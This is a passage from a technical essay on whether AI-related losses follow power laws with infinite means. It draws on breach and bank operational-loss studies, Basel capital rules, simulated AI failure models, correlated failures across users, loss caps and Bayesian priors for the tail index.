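| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 |

An α of 1 or less means an infinite mean. Chen and Wang were looking for examples of infinite means and say their list is only illustrative, so their table can't be used to estimate how often a new kind of loss, such as losses from AI, would have an α below 1. They also note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean.

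The study by Clauset and colleagues, cited for wars and solar flares, did not find convincing evidence of a power law in either. Of the examples, cyber and bank losses are the most similar to AI failures, but researchers have argued about both.

### Data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal records, mostly in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was about the same before and after a surge in breaches that peaked in 2006, and across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. If the ±0.1 is a standard error, the fit uses only about 50 breaches.

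The heavy tail of data breach sizes may come mostly from the mix of small and huge organisations, each of which has an upper limit on the records it can lose. The largest breaches grew roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3, so an organisation can lose V records only if its size exceeds a constant times V^(1/1.3). The number of organisations larger than S falls roughly as 1/S (Zipf's law). If a breach can expose any amount up to the organisation's limit, the probability of losing more than V records falls as V^(−1/1.3), or V^(−0.77), which is close to the measured exponent.

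Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 data breaches reported since 2005. Only the log-normal passed their goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.21). Maillart and Sornette had claimed a power law only for large breaches and compared it with a stretched exponential, not a log-normal, so this result does not refute their claim. Edwards and colleagues call that power law indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal. Their fit departs from the data above a million records, the range that matters most here.

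The two models still give different forecasts. Edwards and colleagues' forecast implies about five malicious breaches a year of at least a million records. The table compares their forecasts with those of a power law with α = 0.7 and the same yearly number of these breaches.

| Breach of at least | Chance within a year, log-normal | Chance within a year, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million records | 76% | 80% |
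| 10 million | 54% | 63% |
| 80 million | 10% | 21% |
| 130 million | 6% | 15% |

In late 2016, Yahoo disclosed two breaches, one of at least 500 million accounts and one of more than a billion. Extending the table puts the chance of a breach of at least 500 million records within three years at about 4% under the log-normal and 18% under the power law. Yahoo's disclosures therefore favour the heavier tail, though evidence from one company is not conclusive.

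The tail index α can also differ between records breached and dollars lost. Edwards and colleagues used two cost models. In one, each record costs a flat $201, which leaves α unchanged. In the other, the cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, so an α of 0.7 for records becomes 0.92 for dollars. An α of 0.8, the upper end of Maillart and Sornette's error range, becomes 1.05, which makes the mean cost finite. The projected cost of three years of breaches was $9 billion to $179 billion with the flat rate and $4 billion to $20 billion with the other model.

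Chen and Wang take their α of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses from two later studies by Eling and co-authors. These studies' agreement with Maillart and Sornette is encouraging, but a wide log-normal distribution can produce similar estimates.

### Bank operational losses

Banks' operational losses, which come from fraud, human error and failed systems, are probably the best-documented business losses that resemble AI failures. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 of these losses from 89 banks, pooled into eight business lines such as retail banking and trading. The peaks-over-threshold method described the largest losses well. According to Chen and Wang, α was below 1 in six of the eight lines, but significantly below 1 at the 95% level in only two.

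The heavy tail of banks' operational losses does not seem to be only an effect of pooling banks of different sizes. Pooling could make the tail look heavier than any single bank's, as it may for data breaches. But de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, analyzed each bank separately and found that a Pareto-type distribution could describe most business lines and types of loss.

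Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examined what such data would mean for risk management, including diversification. If two independent losses each exceed x with probability c · x^(−α), then for large x their sum exceeds x with probability about 2c · x^(−α), because one of the losses accounts for nearly all of the sum. The level that the sum exceeds with a given small probability is therefore about 2^(1/α) times the level for one loss.

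| α | Level for two pooled losses, relative to one |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 |

When α is below 1, pooling risks increases the capital needed per risk. An insurer covering 100 independent risks with α = 0.7 would need about seven times as much capital per risk as an insurer covering one. This matters to anyone who plans to insure AI failures by pooling them across many policies. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) notes that earlier research on cyber losses had not given risk managers a proven way to tell when such losses are worth pooling.

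Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, banking rules let banks set their capital with their own models of operational losses. In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed replacing those models with a standard formula. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) blamed the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices for making banks hard to compare and eroding confidence in their capital ratios. The committee said it aimed to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk.

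Neither reason involves infinite means, but heavy tails probably made the comparison problem worse. The rules required enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. For a bank with 500 losses a year, that is roughly the size that one loss in 500,000 exceeds. If α is 1 and the bank estimates it from the 100 largest of 1,000 recorded losses, the 95% interval for that size runs from about one-eighth of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Two banks with identical risks could therefore report very different capital requirements.

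Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) objected in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* that the standard formula has its own weaknesses, including instability. Setting capital for AI losses from a fitted tail is likely to run into the same trouble, with far less data.

### Models that assume the tail

Some models of AI risk simulate failures instead of estimating a tail. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* simulates a fictional delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. At each stage, an AI system usually does better than the old process but has a small chance of an extreme failure. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, links the stages. In a second version, each stage moves between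 states such as normal operation and major failure.

| Use of AI | Mean cost, copula | Average of worst 5%, copula | Mean cost, states | Average of worst 5%, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 129.8 |
| Picking only | 10.9 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 165.6 |
| All three stages | 11.8 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 210.8 |

The paper concludes that AI typically lowers the mean loss and makes the tail heavier. The mean falls only in the copula version, and in the other version it rises with more AI. The heavier tail follows from the inputs, because the modeller gave the AI stages extra ways to fail badly. The paper calls its results hypothetical and presents the method as a way to compare scenarios, which is fair.

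Assumed tails can also fail to do what the modeller intended. In 2% of cases, the AI forecaster's error comes from a log-normal with a mean of 3.7, meant to represent extreme mistakes. Ordinary errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The ordinary errors are more than 20 in size about 4.6% of the time, but the errors meant to be extreme are that large only about 0.6% of the time.

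Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, by the same author, tries to derive the tail from a mechanism. Some quantity c, such as the computing power behind a system or the strength of attacks on it, varies at random. Below a critical value c₀ the system is safe and the loss is zero. Above c₀ the system jumps to a new state at a distance x from the safe one, and the loss is x^p. In the main example, called a fold, x grows as √(c − c₀). A loss above y then requires

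c > c₀ + K · y^(2/p)

where K is a constant. With p = 2, the loss is proportional to the overshoot c − c₀, so its tail has the same shape as the tail of c. If c has an upper limit, so does the loss. If c is exponential, so is the loss above the threshold. The loss has a power-law tail only if c has one, and Perrier offers no data on c. The theorem calls the loss tail "asymptotically Pareto-like", but that needs an assumption about c that the mechanism does not supply.

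The proof also assumes that x grows without limit as c approaches c₀ from above, which would produce a real power law. If x = (c − c₀)^(−m), the loss exceeds y only when c is less than y^(−1/(mp)) above c₀. As long as c has a positive density there, the probability of that is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)), so α = 1/(mp) whatever the tail of c. But the smallest overshoots would then cause the largest losses, which is hard to believe, and in the fold example the jump instead shrinks to zero near c₀.

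### When one failure reaches every user

Shared deployment makes losses dependent, but that does not imply that single losses follow a power law. Suppose a million customers use one model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 in a year. The expected total is $100,000 whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the total will almost never differ from that by more than $10,000. If all the customers lose money together, the total is zero in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 million in the other.

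The second case is far more dangerous to an insurer, even though its tail ends at $100 million. Letting the share of affected customers vary would not change that limit. A tail index fitted to individual customers' losses would not reveal the danger either, because each loss is exactly $100.

Copulas make the separation explicit, since the modeller chooses the tail of each loss separately from the dependence between losses. The choice of copula also matters. Under the Gaussian copula used in the delivery simulation, failures become less connected as they become more extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, if one stage has a result in its worst 1%, the other does too about 13% of the time. For the worst 0.1%, the figure is about 5%. A fault in a shared model could easily behave in the opposite way, with small errors unrelated and the largest one common to every stage.

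Shared deployment could still produce a power law across incidents in the way Maillart and Sornette describe for breaches. If user numbers across AI systems follow Zipf's law, and each failure harms a fixed share of a system's users equally, the total harm per incident would have α = 1 up to a limit set by the size of the largest system. To test this, researchers would need to know how many people use each system and what share of them a typical failure reaches.

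### Limits on the total loss

No loss can exceed the total that could be lost, so strictly every loss distribution has a finite mean. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better over the range that matters. They add that imposing a limit can give results that vary with the limit chosen and may even be misleading.

Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with α = 0.7 up to a cap. The mean is about $35 million if the cap is $10 billion and about $580 million if it is $100 trillion. Under the higher cap, a typical historical record of 1,000 losses would average only around $70 million, about an eighth of the true mean.

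Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use a known limit. For a loss Y between a minimum L and a maximum H, they define

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformed loss Z is close to the actual loss Y when Y is far below its upper limit H, and goes to infinity as Y approaches H. The analyst fits a power-law tail to Z by the usual methods and then converts the result back, which gives a finite mean for Y. The method needs a defensible value of H. For a bank, H might be its total assets, but for an AI system that many industries use, reasonable estimates of H could differ by a factor of 1,000.

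### A prior and not a measurement

Estimates from other kinds of loss can supply a prior for ξ, which data on AI losses then update. Suppose an analyst bases a normal prior for ξ on the cyber and bank estimates, with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.3. This prior gives a 75% chance that the mean loss is infinite. Suppose 20 large AI losses then give a GPD estimate of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.38. Combining the two gives a mean of about 1.0 for ξ and a 51% chance that the mean loss is infinite.

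Another analyst thinks AI losses are more like financial returns and starts at 0.25, with the same standard deviation. From the same 20 losses, this analyst puts the chance of an infinite mean below 1%. The two results differ only because the analysts chose different analogies. With 311 large losses and the same estimate of 0.7, both would put the chance below 1%.

The best reply to this criticism is that some decisions must be made before 311 losses have been observed. If a single breach of 130 million records would bankrupt a firm, and the yearly risk of one is 6% or 15% depending on the model, the firm should probably buy protection either way. Assuming too light a tail can bankrupt the firm, which is much worse than wasting some money by assuming too heavy a one. Chen and Wang similarly argue that methods relying on a finite mean need great caution if an analyst cannot exclude an infinite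 one. That seems right when a loss would be ruinous and irreversible.

A cautious prior must also apply to the alternative to the AI system. *R-BED* defines the incremental loss from AI as the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated baseline, which can be negative. Banks' operational losses had an estimated α of 0.7 to 1.2 long before they used modern AI. If both options have an infinite mean loss, the difference between the means is undefined, and a heavy-tailed prior does not determine whether to adopt the system.

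*R-BED* reserves tail measures for cases with a defensible loss distribution. For other cases, it calls for severe but plausible scenarios, with their assumptions listed and no probabilities attached. The firm then checks whether it could survive each scenario, even when the expected loss is low. An insurer could act on such a scenario by capping its total payout across all policies for any one model's failure, which would limit its loss from that failure whatever the true α.
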